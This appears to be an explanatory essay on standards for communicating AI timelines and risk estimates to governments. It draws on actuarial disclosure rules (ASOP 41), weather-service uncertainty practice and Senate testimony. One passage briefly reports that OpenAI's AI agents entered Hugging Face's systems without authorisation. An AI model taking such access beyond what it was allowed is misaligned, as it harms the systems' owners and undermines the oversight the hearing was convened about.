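# Professional standards for communicating AI risk forecasts to policymakers

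## How AI forecasts reach governments, and what a professional standard is

Governments that make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) depend on forecasts of when AI systems will be able to do certain kinds of work and how likely they are to cause certain kinds of harm. Officials have received forecasts from other fields for much longer. Actuaries estimate what pensions and insurance will cost, weather services warn of storms, and intelligence analysts judge what foreign states may do, all under written rules about what they must tell the people who rely on them. AI forecasters have no comparable profession and few such rules.

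On 30 September 2026 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI agents, programs that pursue a goal on a computer with little supervision. One witness was Daniel Kokotajlo, who once forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. He said that AI companies were starting to train AI systems to do all of AI research. He then estimated when they might succeed: "I personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028" (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

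That sentence gives a probability and a date, and it comes from a named person. An actuary would also have had to state the assumptions behind the number. A weather service would have had to track its accuracy, so that the senators could learn how often its earlier 50% forecasts came true. An American intelligence analyst would have had to say how good the evidence was, separately from how probable the event was, and to explain any change from an earlier judgement. No rule required Kokotajlo to do any of this. A five-minute talk leaves little room for it, though the subcommittee also received a longer written statement.

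### The channels

Testimony is the most direct way for a forecast to reach lawmakers. Witnesses speak for a few minutes, file a written statement and take questions. The September hearing followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents entered, without authorisation, the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to appear, so the senators did not hear from one of the few people with inside knowledge of how far research has been automated. They did hear from Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he wanted policymakers to have facts about "what we have actually observed from AI systems".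 The Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs, on its page *Rogue AI* (2026), listed each written statement with a name, a job title and a download link. The page does not show which statements report measurements and which make forecasts.

Official scientific assessments are slower. Governments ask scientists to review the evidence and agree on a text, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) did in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report's first edition came out in January 2025. It needed two updates before the end of that year because AI capabilities were advancing too fast for an annual cycle, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the US policy research organisation RAND.

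Companies that build AI publish risk reports on their own models, and publicly traded ones must also describe the risks to their business in filings with securities regulators. Think tanks and small research groups write scenarios, such as the well-known *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025.

Surveys ask experts for dates or probabilities and report the middle answer. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Numbers also move from one channel to another. An official who reads the 2047 date in a RAND study is two steps away from the researchers who answered the survey, and may never see how the question was worded.

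### The terms

A *forecast* is a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, by a stated time. Kokotajlo's sentence is an *AI timeline*, which is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. An *AI risk estimate* assigns a probability, a range or a ranking to a harm over a stated period. An invented example is "a 2% chance that an AI-assisted attack blacks out a national power grid before 2030".

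A *projection* is a statement of what follows if stated assumptions hold, with no claim that they will. Extrapolating METR's "time horizon" gives an example. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Sarma and colleagues report a horizon of nearly five hours for a leading model in December 2025, and a doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. If a horizon *h* doubles every *d* months, it reaches a target *H* after *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*) months. Going from five hours to 160 hours, or four working weeks, takes five doublings, which is 35 months and gives a date of November 2028. With a doubling time of five months, the date is January 2028. Both are sound projections, because the arithmetic is right. Either becomes a forecast only when somebody asserts that the doubling will continue at that pace.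 Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, warns that picking an indicator, estimating its growth and solving for a date yields a meaningful date only if the target is well defined and the measurements are comparable.

A *scenario* describes a possible future, with or without a probability. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues would like officials to treat AI forecasts in much the same way.

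A *range* gives two values and the probability that the outcome will fall between them, such as "between 2027 and 2035, with 80% probability". Without the 80%, the reader cannot tell whether the forecaster thinks the outcome is nearly certain to fall between those years or only as likely as not.

*Likelihood* and *confidence* are easy to confuse. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the evidence behind that estimate is. Someone who has counted 50 red and 50 black balls into an urn can say with high confidence that the likelihood of drawing red is 50%. Someone who has never looked into the urn might also say 50%, but with very little confidence. Kokotajlo only hints at low confidence with the word "guess", and a senator could take it for modesty.

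*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 30% if it rains on three in ten of the days given a 30% chance of rain. *Verification* is the routine scoring of past forecasts, which makes it possible to check calibration.

The *intended user* is the person or body a forecaster identifies as entitled to rely on the forecast, such as the trustees of the pension fund that commissioned a valuation. The *information date* is the date up to which the forecaster considered evidence. Costa gives one at the top of the paper, 12 August 2026. The date matters a good deal in AI, where Sarma and colleagues count four laboratories that released major new models within 25 days in late 2025. A *conflict of interest* is a financial, professional or personal stake that could bias a forecaster or seem to, as when an employee who holds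 shares in an AI company tells a ministry how soon the company's products will transform the economy.

### What makes a standard professional

Many people have written good advice on forecasting. Advice becomes a professional standard when it is written down, an organization is responsible for the text, certain people are required to follow it, and they can be penalized for ignoring it. The standards for American actuaries meet all four conditions, which makes them a convenient model.

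The Actuarial Standards Board alone decides whether the United States needs an Actuarial Standard of Practice, what goes into it and when to repeal it, according to *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 1* (2013). The country's actuarial organisations require their members, through a code of conduct, to satisfy whatever standards apply to their work. A separate body, the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline, investigates complaints and may recommend a punishment. The member's own organisation then decides whether to impose it.

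The disciplinary board rarely recommends discipline. Its *Annual Summary of Activities* (2026) lists 24 inquiries in progress during 2025. The board closed nine of them and recommended discipline in two. Since 1992 it has completed 716 inquiries and recommended discipline in 61, or about one in twelve. Some of the allegations in the 2025 cases concerned how forecasts are communicated, such as failing to identify the key assumptions in a report or to disclose a potential conflict of interest.

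The same board answered 114 requests for confidential guidance in 2025, nearly five times the number of inquiries. Actuaries asked how to respond to a manager who wants a report altered, whether a talk to a general audience counts as professional work, and how the code applies to analyses on a public website. An AI forecaster with a blog or a job at a laboratory can face all of these problems but has no similar board to consult.

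Actuarial texts contain both binding rules and guidance, distinguished by their wording. "Must" means that the Actuarial Standards Board sees no reasonable alternative. "Should" marks the normal practice, from which an actuary may depart on professional judgement. Departing from either is a deviation that the actuary has to disclose, and it is not a breach if properly disclosed. Some actuaries objected to this in 2012 because they had never understood "should" to carry a duty to disclose. "May" introduces a course that is reasonable in many circumstances and carries no duty. Practice notes, textbooks and research papers are only guidance, as are draft standards until their effective date.

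These rules do not prescribe the number. The Actuarial Standards Board accepts that two actuaries can follow the same standard, use reasonable methods, and reach different results. This matters for the objection that AI forecasting is too young for professional standards. The field is young, and Sarma and colleagues compare it to the early days of climate projection, with few independent models and little checking of one team's work by another. Its youth is a strong reason not to prescribe a method, but a much weaker reason not to require forecasters to state the method they used, since readers need that information most where methods are unsettled.

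Employers, like professions, can hold people to a standard. Weather services and intelligence agencies issue directives to their own staff, and can enforce them only with the sanctions available to any employer.

AI forecasters have made more progress on the written text of a standard than on its other parts, but they have only several drafts. Costa proposes five questions for auditing the evidence behind a dated forecast, including whether different versions of a benchmark (a standard test of AI ability) are properly linked. Costa also voluntarily provides an information date and statements on funding and financial interests. But no organization owns these questions, and the next author can ignore them without consequence. AI forecasters also have no common membership. A professor, a chief executive and an anonymous blogger may all forecast AI, and no code covers all three.

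Some narrower duties exist. RAND requires its researchers to disclose conflicts of interest and puts their publications through review. The U.S. House of Representatives requires witnesses from outside government to submit a CV and to disclose federal grants and contracts as well as payments from foreign governments. Sludge (2021), a news site that covers money in politics, reported that witnesses routinely avoided these disclosures by declaring that they spoke only for themselves. It also reported that the House then required every witness to disclose any fiduciary role, such as a directorship, in an organisation with an interest in the subject. Committees can add their own requirements, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*. The House rules concern the witness's money and positions, so a witness can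 comply in full and still present a probability without giving its assumptions, a range or a track record. The rules also do not apply in the Senate, where Kokotajlo spoke.

As for penalties, outside the general law a careless AI forecaster risks some reputation, provided that somebody goes back and checks.

### Eight questions

Apart from what is specific to pensions, storms and foreign armies, the rules of the three professions can be reduced to eight questions. The questions work equally well for judging a rulebook, by whether it requires forecasters to answer them, and a single forecast, by whether the forecaster answered them.

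1. **Who is responsible?** Somebody has to answer for the forecast by name. Sarma and colleagues let AI models draft most of their prose, said so, and accepted responsibility for any remaining errors.
2. **What exactly is forecast, and by when?** In the 2023 survey the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour it was 2116. A headline about "human-level AI" could carry either year.
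3. **On what assumptions?** Sarma and colleagues assume that investment and technical improvement will persist at some rate, and warn that a long stagnation would change the picture substantially.
4. **With what range or probability?** A bare year, such as "AGI in 2030" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people), gives neither.
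5. **On what evidence, and how good is it?** Costa looked at 62 AI systems and found only seven with both a public estimate of training compute, the computing power spent on building the system, and a METR time horizon. A curve that relates the two rests on those seven.
6. **What changed since the last forecast?** Late in 2025 Kokotajlo moved a date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. The 2028 date in the Senate was for automated AI research, which is a different target, so a listener could not tell whether the forecast had moved again.
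7. **What interests does the forecaster have?** Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, found that five of the seventeen authors of an article urging a high standard of evidence for AI regulation had ties to industry that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta.
8. **How did past forecasts turn out?** Nobody has a record on AGI, because it has not arrived. Many forecasters do have one on shorter questions, such as the score an AI system would reach on a given test by a given date, though success there may not carry over to the distant and vaguer ones.

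"Nobody knows yet" is an acceptable answer to any of these questions except the first. A forecaster who writes that no comparable forecast has reached its resolution date has answered the eighth question, and an official can take that into account. If the forecaster doesn't address the question, the official has to guess whether the track record is missing or bad.

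## What actuaries must disclose

Most American actuarial standards cover one kind of work, such as pricing health insurance or valuing pensions, but Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41 (ASOP 41) covers whatever an actuary tells other people in a professional capacity.

The version in force is the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41* (2010), which took effect on 1 May 2011. The Board issued a first draft of a replacement in June 2022, a second in late 2024 and a third on 2 March 2026. Comments on the third draft closed on 1 June, and in late June the Board's *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* still listed it among the unadopted texts. The 87 comment letters on the three drafts are worth reading because working actuaries explain in them which duties they find hard to carry out.

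The standard applies to speech as well as writing. The 2010 text defines "actuarial documents" to include recordings, websites and hearing transcripts, so it would cover an actuary who testified to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of an employer or client. An actuary who makes an unrecorded remark must consider which disclosures are appropriate, and should consider following up with a document if the remark may be passed on to others. When a commentator asked for clarification on how the rules apply to social media and white papers, the Actuarial Standards Board (2024) replied, in a response published with its second draft, that the definition already includes communication in any form.

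Actuarial services are services to a "principal", meaning a client or employer. This limit would matter a good deal for AI forecasting, because someone who publishes a forecast on a personal blog, for nobody in particular, has no principal.

### What goes into a report

An actuary who intends anyone to rely on a finding should complete an actuarial report. The report can consist of several documents, including emails and web pages, as long as the actuary tells the user which ones belong to it. The 2010 requirements cover most of the eight questions.

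| Question | What the actuary has to provide |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The name of the responsible actuary, and a statement that the actuary meets the profession's qualification standards |
| What exactly is forecast, and by when? | The findings, the scope and purpose of the work, the intended users, and any limits on use |
| On what assumptions? | The assumptions and methods, in enough detail for another actuary to appraise them |
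| With what range or probability? | Any cautions about risk and uncertainty, but no range or probability |
| On what evidence, and how good is it? | The data, the information date, important later events, and any outside information for which the actuary takes no responsibility |
| What changed since the last forecast? | If the results differ materially, a statement that the earlier ones are no longer valid, with the reason |
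| What interests does the forecaster have? | Any conflict of interest that is not apparent |
| How did past forecasts turn out? | Nothing |

An actuary's report must explain its assumptions and methods clearly enough for another actuary in the same field to judge whether the work is reasonable. The official who receives the report may be unable to judge this, but can hire someone who can. Before the Board adopted the 2010 text, one commentator objected that this was more than a lay reader needed. The Board kept the requirement and suggested putting the technical material in an appendix.

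Becker (2025) raised a more serious objection for a working group of the Casualty Actuarial Society, whose members specialise in property and accident insurance. As models grow more complex, a colleague in the same field may not know enough to appraise them. Two actuaries with the same data can also reach quite different judgements. The second draft also expressly allows actuaries to protect confidential methods, which conflicts with their duty to explain. An AI company that forecasts from its unreleased models faces the same conflict.

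The rule on uncertainty is weaker. Under the 2010 text, the actuary only has to consider which cautions to include. The second draft requires "a statement about possible uncertainty or risk", which Becker considered much too vague and likely to produce broad disclaimers. The working group's alternative wording invites the actuary to describe how large the risk might be and under what conditions it would matter. In comments from its life insurance council on the third draft, the American Academy of Actuaries (2026) worried that the word "possible" would require actuaries to address every conceivable risk, including immaterial ones. Neither of the criticized wordings would require a number, and a statement as uninformative to an official as "actual results may differ" would arguably comply.

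Actuaries may also leave items out when circumstances justify it, for example during a union negotiation. They must be ready to defend the omission, and the Board warns against omissions in reports that may circulate widely. Kent (2026), writing for the Academy's casualty council, wanted to end this freedom for formal reports because regulators, auditors and examiners read reports that were not addressed to them. The council would still allow a shorter version in, say, a meeting with executives who already know the background. The same rule seems sensible for forecasts to governments, since briefings are usually passed on to other people.

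### Using somebody else's assumption

Clients often give actuaries an assumption to use. For example, a town that sponsors a pension fund might ask for a valuation that assumes the fund's investments earn 7% a year. If the actuary's report doesn't identify who is responsible for that assumption, the 2010 text treats the actuary as responsible.

The same text lets an actuary say nothing about a client's assumption if the actuary thinks it does not "conflict significantly" with a reasonable one. The actuary must disclose only a significant conflict, or that they could not judge the assumption without a lot of extra work or were not qualified to judge it. When the actuary makes no comment, a reader cannot tell whether the actuary examined the assumption and liked it or found it barely tolerable.

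The second draft would end the silence. An actuary who disclaims responsibility for a material assumption would have to identify it, name the party that set it, explain why that party did so and describe how far the actuary reviewed it. The actuary would then have to make one of four statements:

1. The actuary has reviewed the assumption and finds it reasonable and consistent with the scope of the assignment.
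2. The assumption does not significantly conflict with what the actuary would consider reasonable.
3. The assumption does significantly conflict with what the actuary would consider reasonable. The actuary must then explain how it conflicts, why the report still uses it, and what this means for anyone relying on the results.
4. The actuary could not judge whether the assumption is reasonable. The actuary must then explain why, and again what this means for anyone relying on the results.

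These four statements are only proposed and are not yet binding. In 2010 the Actuarial Standards Board rejected a request for a positive statement of agreement as impractical and unnecessary, but in 2022 it proposed one itself in *Actuarial Communications*. The vast majority of the 18 letters that addressed the question were in favour. The Board has consistently refused to let actuaries simply disclaim an assumption. When a commentator asked in 2010 that actuaries be allowed to disclose only that an assumption was not theirs and did not represent their judgement, the Board replied that this would let them avoid professional responsibility.

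Suppose a labour ministry asks an economist to estimate how many jobs AI will displace by 2035, using an AI company's published date for AGI. The economist could give an estimate and simply cite the company for the date. Having to choose one of the four statements would require the economist to take a position on that date. Many would probably choose the last one, and the ministry would then know that nobody it had hired was vouching for the date on which the estimate depends.

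When a law sets an assumption, the actuary names the law and the assumption and states that the report follows the law, whether or not the actuary thinks the assumption is reasonable.

### When an earlier conclusion no longer holds

Readers of a forecast may never hear that the forecaster has revised it. Under the 2010 text, an actuary who returns to the same issue and reaches a materially different result should make clear in the new communication that the earlier result is no longer valid and explain why it changed. An actuary who announces the change orally should follow up with a document.

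The drafters have had trouble with the wording. An early version of the 2010 text would have required actuaries to "reconcile" the two results, which several commentators found too strong. The first draft revision, in 2022, asked the actuary only to tell recipients of the earlier communication about the change. The second again called for a declaration that the old conclusions are "no longer valid", but only where the new report "invalidates" them and only on the same assignment.

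Becker asked what "invalidates" means. An insurer's actuary repeatedly estimates the eventual cost of claims, and the estimate changes as new claims come in, so it would be odd to declare the previous figure invalid each time. The working group was more worried about hindsight. If an actuary signs a reasonable opinion that an insurer has set enough money aside, and events prove years later that it had not, does the actuary have to call the original opinion invalid? In 2026 Kent raised a related problem with the phrase "same assignment", which might mean a corrected version of one report or the next report in a yearly series. The casualty council thought the second meaning would place too high a burden on the profession.

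The objections are fair, but they apply more to the word "mistake" than to the duty to disclose a change. A forecast can be replaced without having been wrong to make. Kokotajlo's earlier date for AGI, for instance, may well have been a reasonable reading of the evidence when he gave it. Officials need to know that he no longer holds it, and whether he changed it because of new evidence, a corrected error or a different definition. A rule could require this disclosure without asking anyone to admit to a mistake.

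### Departing from the standard

Under ASOP 41, an actuary who departs from a standard is in breach unless they disclose the nature of the departure, the reason for it and its effect.

The effect on the result is the hardest thing to disclose. An actuary might value a pension plan from last year's membership list because the employer has lost this year's. The actuary can easily say that the list is old and explain why it was used. To describe the effect, the actuary has to estimate how different the result might have been with the right list, perhaps by looking at how much membership changed in earlier years.

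An actuary who departs from the standard must explain why in the report, where the client and other actuaries can read the explanation. A poor explanation can itself become grounds for a complaint, so the standard is not simply optional. This arrangement also lets the Board write firm rules without foreseeing every case, which is a large advantage in a field with unsettled methods. Under such a rule, an AI forecaster could decline to give a range but would have to explain why and say what the reader loses without one.

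### Conflicts of interest

Two sets of rules apply, and they protect different people. The first is the profession's Code of Professional Conduct. Under Precept 7, an actuary may not knowingly do work that involves an actual or potential conflict of interest unless the actuary can still act fairly, has disclosed the conflict to all the clients or employers whose interests it affects, and has express agreement from all of them. An actuary who cannot be fair must therefore decline the work even if every client or employer agrees to it.

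Precept 7 covers disclosure between the actuary and the principal, so if an insurer commissions a report and passes it to a legislator, it gives the legislator no right to disclosure. ASOP 41 addresses this by putting the disclosure in the report. Under the 2010 text, actuaries who are not fully independent, whether because of money, their employer or anything else, should disclose the relevant facts that would not be apparent to a reader. These include any situation in which they advocate for one side or could appear to. Financial disclosures should cover sources of material compensation that the actuary knows of or could reasonably find out about.

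The conflict-of-interest disclosure was nearly dropped from the standard. The 2022 draft kept it and drew few comments on it. One asked the Board to restore the limit to material compensation, another to delete the sentence on advocacy, and others to refer to Precept 7 or to direct the disclosure to the intended user. The Board then deleted the whole section and recorded the deletion without giving a reason. The second draft's disclosure list, items (a) to (p), does not include conflicts of interest. Actuaries would still have had their duties to clients under Precept 7, but outside readers of the report would have lost the only such disclosure meant for them.

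The third draft restores most of it. Item 4.2(d) would require a report to disclose "any pertinent relationship that is not apparent" if the actuary is not financially and organisationally independent. Several groups within the American Academy of Actuaries want to reword this duty but keep it. In the Academy's *Comments on Third Exposure Draft of Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 41* (2026), its pension committees worried that an actuary at a large global firm might not know that another office does business with an interested party. They proposed either limiting the duty to relationships that the actuary knows of or could reasonably discover, or referring to Precept 6, the part of the Code on disclosing who pays the actuary. The Academy's life insurance council would extend the duty to any relationship or circumstance that could impair independence, because Precept 7 covers potential conflicts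 as well as actual ones.

The phrase "not apparent" leaves a lot to judgement in every version. A forecast on an AI company's letterhead makes the forecaster's employment there apparent, but doesn't reveal a large holding of the company's shares.

### Models and the British standard

ASOP 41 leaves most questions about models to ASOP 56, *Modeling*, which the Board adopted in 2019. An actuary who relies on a model has to understand it, check that it suits the purpose, and disclose its material limitations, its known weaknesses, and how far the work relies on models that other people built. The actuary also has to check the output as a whole, because assumptions that look reasonable one by one may be unreasonable in combination if each is slightly optimistic. This check is especially useful for long forecasts. During the revision of ASOP 41, a commentator asked for a similar check on assumptions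 set by other parties, but the Board decided this was outside that standard's scope.

In the United Kingdom, the Financial Reporting Council writes the equivalent rules. It is a public regulator that took over the job from the profession after the insurer Equitable Life nearly collapsed. Its general standard, Technical Actuarial Standard 100 (TAS 100), is meant to let users place a high degree of reliance on actuarial information. That information, including what it conveys about uncertainty, must be relevant, complete, comprehensible and based on transparent assumptions. A British actuary could satisfy every expert and still fall short if the pension trustees could not follow the report. Under the American test, another actuary must be able to appraise the work, which is easier to check but less help to the trustees.

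### Who disciplines actuaries

In the United States, a case that begins with the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline can at worst end with the actuary losing their professional designation, according to *The Rules That Bind*, which the consultancy Rael & Letson wrote for its clients. In Britain, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries disciplines its members, and the Financial Reporting Council can take over cases that raise a matter of public interest.

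Losing a designation hurts because the law reserves some work for people who hold one. In the United States, for example, an insurer needs a qualified actuary to sign an opinion on its reserves. Nobody needs a credential to forecast AI, so a member expelled from an association of AI forecasters would lose some standing but could still legally do the work. Governments could change this by accepting certain forecasts only from people bound by a professional code.

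### A 75-year forecast for Congress

The best-known actuarial forecast to a government is the annual report of the trustees of Social Security, the American public pension system. Most of the trustees are senior members of the administration, including the Secretary of the Treasury. The trustees choose the assumptions, and the Social Security Administration's actuaries make the 75-year projections.

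The 2025 Social Security trustees' report gives projections under three sets of assumptions. The intermediate set, the trustees' best estimate, has women eventually bearing 1.9 children on average and productivity growing by about 1.6% a year. The low-cost set has 2.1 children and about 1.9% growth, and the high-cost set has 1.6 children and about 1.3%. Under the intermediate assumptions, the combined trust funds would run out in 2034, after which income would cover 81% of scheduled benefits.

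The low-cost and high-cost sets are scenarios that push nearly every assumption in the same direction at once, and the trustees attach no probability to them. To get probabilities, the actuaries run a separate model 5,000 times, letting birth rates, wages, inflation and other quantities fluctuate from year to year much as they have in the past. They then report the ranges that contain 80% and 95% of the results. These ranges are centred on the trustees' intermediate assumptions, so they account for random fluctuations much better than for the possibility that those assumptions are wrong.

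The report also explains why its forecast changed from the previous year. The 75-year shortfall rose from 3.50% of taxable wages in the 2024 report to 3.82% in 2025. The trustees broke the increase down by cause, including a new law that raised benefits for some former public employees and their own decision to assume a slower recovery in the birth rate. An appendix lists the shortfall and projected exhaustion date from past reports going back to the early 1980s. The list lets a member of Congress quickly see how much the forecast has changed, but it doesn't verify the projections, because it doesn't compare them with what happened.

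Finally, the law requires the Chief Actuary to sign an opinion on whether the methods are generally accepted in the profession and whether the assumptions and cost estimates are reasonable. The actuary therefore judges the work of politically appointed superiors in the same report that contains it. Usually the opinion is favourable and few people notice it. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, has a similar report. In 2010 its Chief Actuary, Richard Foster, used his opinion to warn that the projections were not a reasonable expectation of what would happen. They had to follow current law, which scheduled cuts in doctors' fees that Foster did not believe Congress would allow. He referred readers to an alternative projection with higher costs.

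## What weather services must say about uncertainty

Weather services routinely score their past forecasts, because a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain for tomorrow knows within two days whether it rained. Much of what these services tell the public about uncertainty depends on that record. The American standard for actuaries does not require them to report how their past forecasts turned out, but actuaries have far more rules on conflicts of interest than weather services do.

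### Advice from the World Meteorological Organization

*Guidelines on Communicating Forecast Uncertainty* (Gill, Rubiera et al., 2008) is the basic text on the subject from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, climate and water. It argues that people who know how uncertain a forecast is make better decisions, have more realistic expectations and trust the weather service more, and that a service damages its credibility if it overstates its accuracy.

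Weather services communicate uncertainty mainly to help people make better decisions. A farmer who wants rain to wash in fertiliser may wait for an 80% chance, while the organiser of an outdoor event may worry at a much lower one. An emergency agency may evacuate a town when the chance of destructive winds is only 10%. A forecaster who says only "rain" or "no rain" picks one threshold for everyone without knowing what any of them stands to lose.

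If a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, it pays for itself on average whenever the probability of the event exceeds *C*/*L*. For an evacuation that costs $20 million and would prevent $400 million of harm, the threshold is 5%, so a 10% forecast justifies evacuating. The agency has to accept that about nine in ten evacuations ordered on 10% forecasts will prove unnecessary, and Gill and colleagues want users to understand this beforehand.

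According to WMO's *Guidelines on Ensemble Prediction Systems and Forecasting* (2012), forecasters who ignore probabilities below 20%, or even below 10%, may miss the most important events. The same reasoning applies to a 2% estimate of an AI catastrophe, if there are grounds for that estimate.

For written forecasts, Gill and colleagues recommend words with fixed numerical meanings. Their scale has nine steps, from "extremely unlikely" (less than 1%) through "possible" (30% to 44%) to "extremely likely" (more than 99%). Charts can show a temperature range that widens with time, with a label explaining that the temperature should fall inside it nine times out of ten. In a briefing or radio interview, the forecaster can describe the most likely outcome and an alternative. In its 2012 guidelines, WMO suggests a single alternative, often the worst case, and advises forecasters not to imply that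 one of the two must come true. Writers of AI scenarios could follow the same advice.

Fixed scales go back at least to 1906, when W. E. Cooke proposed attaching a number from 1 to 5 to weather forecasts in Western Australia. They are easy to get wrong. The 2008 guidelines reproduce the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, with two entries swapped, so that "very likely" means more than 99% and "virtually certain" means more than 90%. *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty for Service Providers* (Gill, 2008) gives the correct version.

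People tend to use stronger words for a severe event than for an equally likely mild one, and listeners who expect exaggeration discount what they hear. Gill and colleagues therefore want a number next to the defined word. Colours can also mislead. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology once showed a 49% chance of a wet season in yellow and a 51% chance in green, which made nearly identical forecasts look like opposites. It later showed everything from 40% to 60% in white or grey.

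A 50% forecast is a strong warning when the event normally happens one day in twenty, but many people take it to mean that the forecaster is undecided. Forecasters who avoid 50% by saying 45% or 55% make their forecasts worse overall. Gill and colleagues advise adding the normal frequency, as in "about twice the normal chance for this time of year". AI forecasters often can't do this, because nothing like the event has happened before. The senators who heard Kokotajlo's 50% forecast, for example, had no normal frequency to compare it with.

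### How far the advice binds

No weather service has to follow the 2008 guidelines. According to the cover note, the document is not an official WMO publication, and Gill and colleagues only "encourage" services to use it. The 2012 guidelines are official and strongly recommend communicating uncertainty in every forecast, but they don't require it.

WMO's Technical Regulations carry more weight. In October 2025 the WMO Congress, which represents all member countries, endorsed a new section on early warning services. WMO's *Endorsement of Early Warning Services Technical Regulations by the World Meteorological Congress* (2026), a letter to the members, describes the section as a regulatory framework to guide members in designing, running and improving those services. Under WMO's convention, a member that finds a technical requirement impracticable must tell the Secretary-General and explain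 why, much as an actuary must disclose a departure from a standard.

Employers set the rules that individual forecasters must follow. Under the National Weather Service's *WFO Public Weather Forecast Products Specifications* (2020), every local forecast office in the United States publishes a "forecast discussion" at least twice a day, a short, fairly technical text for officials, other agencies and the media. Forecasters should say how confident they are, where the computer models differ, and which model looks most correct and why. They should also explain any large departure from the automated guidance and any significant change from the previous forecast. They may not include editorial comments.

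An AI forecaster could adopt this format almost unchanged, for example to explain a revised date.

### From model runs to a percentage

A weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and calculates how the weather will develop. The estimate is never perfect, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, an error too small to notice can make a forecast for several days ahead badly wrong. Forecasters therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions, often with small changes to the model as well. This set of runs is called an *ensemble*. Forecasters can be fairly confident when nearly all the runs produce similar weather, but not when half of them produce a major storm and the other half don't.

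The initial estimate of the probability is the share of forecast runs in which the event occurs. If 17 of 50 runs bring at least 2 mm of rain in twelve hours, the probability is 34%. If no run does, the probability is still above zero, because another run might have. *Consideration of Probability*, in the forecast guide of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), suggests that 1% or 2% may be appropriate in such a case. One textbook rule adds one to the count and two to the number of runs, which changes 0/50 to 1/52, or about 2%, and 17/50 to 18/52, or about 35%.

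Forecasters then correct the runs, because all runs of one model share its faults. If the model is always too warm in a certain valley, all 50 runs will be too warm there. They compare past forecasts with instrument records and remove the systematic error, then widen or narrow the spread of the runs to match the size of past errors. Some centres also run the current model on old weather, which gives them a longer record to learn from.

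Finally, the forecasters check the calibration of the corrected probabilities over many forecasts, because one outcome can't show whether a 30% forecast was right. The Brier score summarizes the record as the average squared difference between each stated probability and what happened.

Forecasts of rare events are much harder to check. In one of WMO's examples, forecasts of force 10 winds were useful up to a probability of about 30%, but there were too few cases to judge them above that. Correction can make forecasts of extreme weather worse, because ordinary weather dominates the record. WMO suggests estimating forecast skill for extreme events from results for less severe ones, but accepts that reliable verification is often impossible.

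AI forecasters can easily imitate the first step by taking METR's time horizon, trying a thousand plausible doubling times and counting how many produce a four-week horizon by the end of 2028. The result is only a share of model runs. Turning it into a trustworthy probability would require correcting it against a record of similar forecasts, and no such record exists for AGI.

A forecast probability also depends on the period it covers. If the chance of rain is 40% on Friday and 20% on Saturday, the chance of rain on at least one of the two days is between 40% and 60%, depending on how the two are related. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 52%. Similarly, an AI forecaster can give 15% for "during 2028" and 50% for "by the end of 2028" without contradiction, and an official who sees only one of these numbers may get the wrong impression.

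ECMWF also tells forecasters not to extrapolate a trend in probabilities. If successive forecasts put the chance of a storm on Sunday at 10%, 20% and 30%, the next may be higher, lower or the same. A forecaster with good reason to expect 40% tomorrow should be saying 40% already. Similarly, the median date in one survey of AI timelines came 13 years closer in one year, but that is no reason to subtract another 13.

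### The probability of precipitation

Americans most often see an ensemble's output as a "chance of rain", officially called the *probability of precipitation*. The National Weather Service's *National Digital Forecast Database and Local Database Description and Specifications* (2019) sets the threshold at 0.01 inch (about 0.25 mm) in a specified 12-hour period, so traces don't count. The probability applies to any given point in the forecast area, according to the website of the Service's office in Birmingham, Alabama. It doesn't indicate how hard or how long it will rain.

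The words "any given point" matter because rain somewhere in an area is a different and usually more probable event than rain at one particular place in it. ECMWF gives the example of a 70% chance of heavy rain somewhere in Belgium together with a 10% chance at Brussels Airport. Members of the public often misread such numbers, and specialists can misread them too. Gill and colleagues write that most New Yorkers correctly understand 30% as a 3 in 10 chance of rain wherever you are in the city, but in Gill's own article this became "somewhere in the city".

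To avoid such confusion, Gill and colleagues want forecasters to ask whether they could objectively verify a forecast. Forecasters can check a threshold of 0.01 inch of rain with a rain gauge, but no comparable instrument measures "human-level AI".

The Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, had its forecasters practise before it gave the public any probabilities. In June 1965 George Cressman, its director of meteorological services, wrote to the regional directors that probability was likely the most practical way to communicate uncertainty. *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (Diemer, 1966) describes the practice programme in the western states, where six forecast centres and 26 local stations made daily forecasts for up to 72 hours ahead from October 1965 to March 1966. The Bureau scored the forecasts and returned the results each month. The scores showed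 that forecasters gave high probabilities too often.

The public forecasts began in the spring of 1966, according to the federal memorandum *The Effect of Varying the Probability Threshold for Mentioning Precipitation* (1973). *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1984) dates the nationwide programme to 1965, but that was the year of the first practice forecasts.

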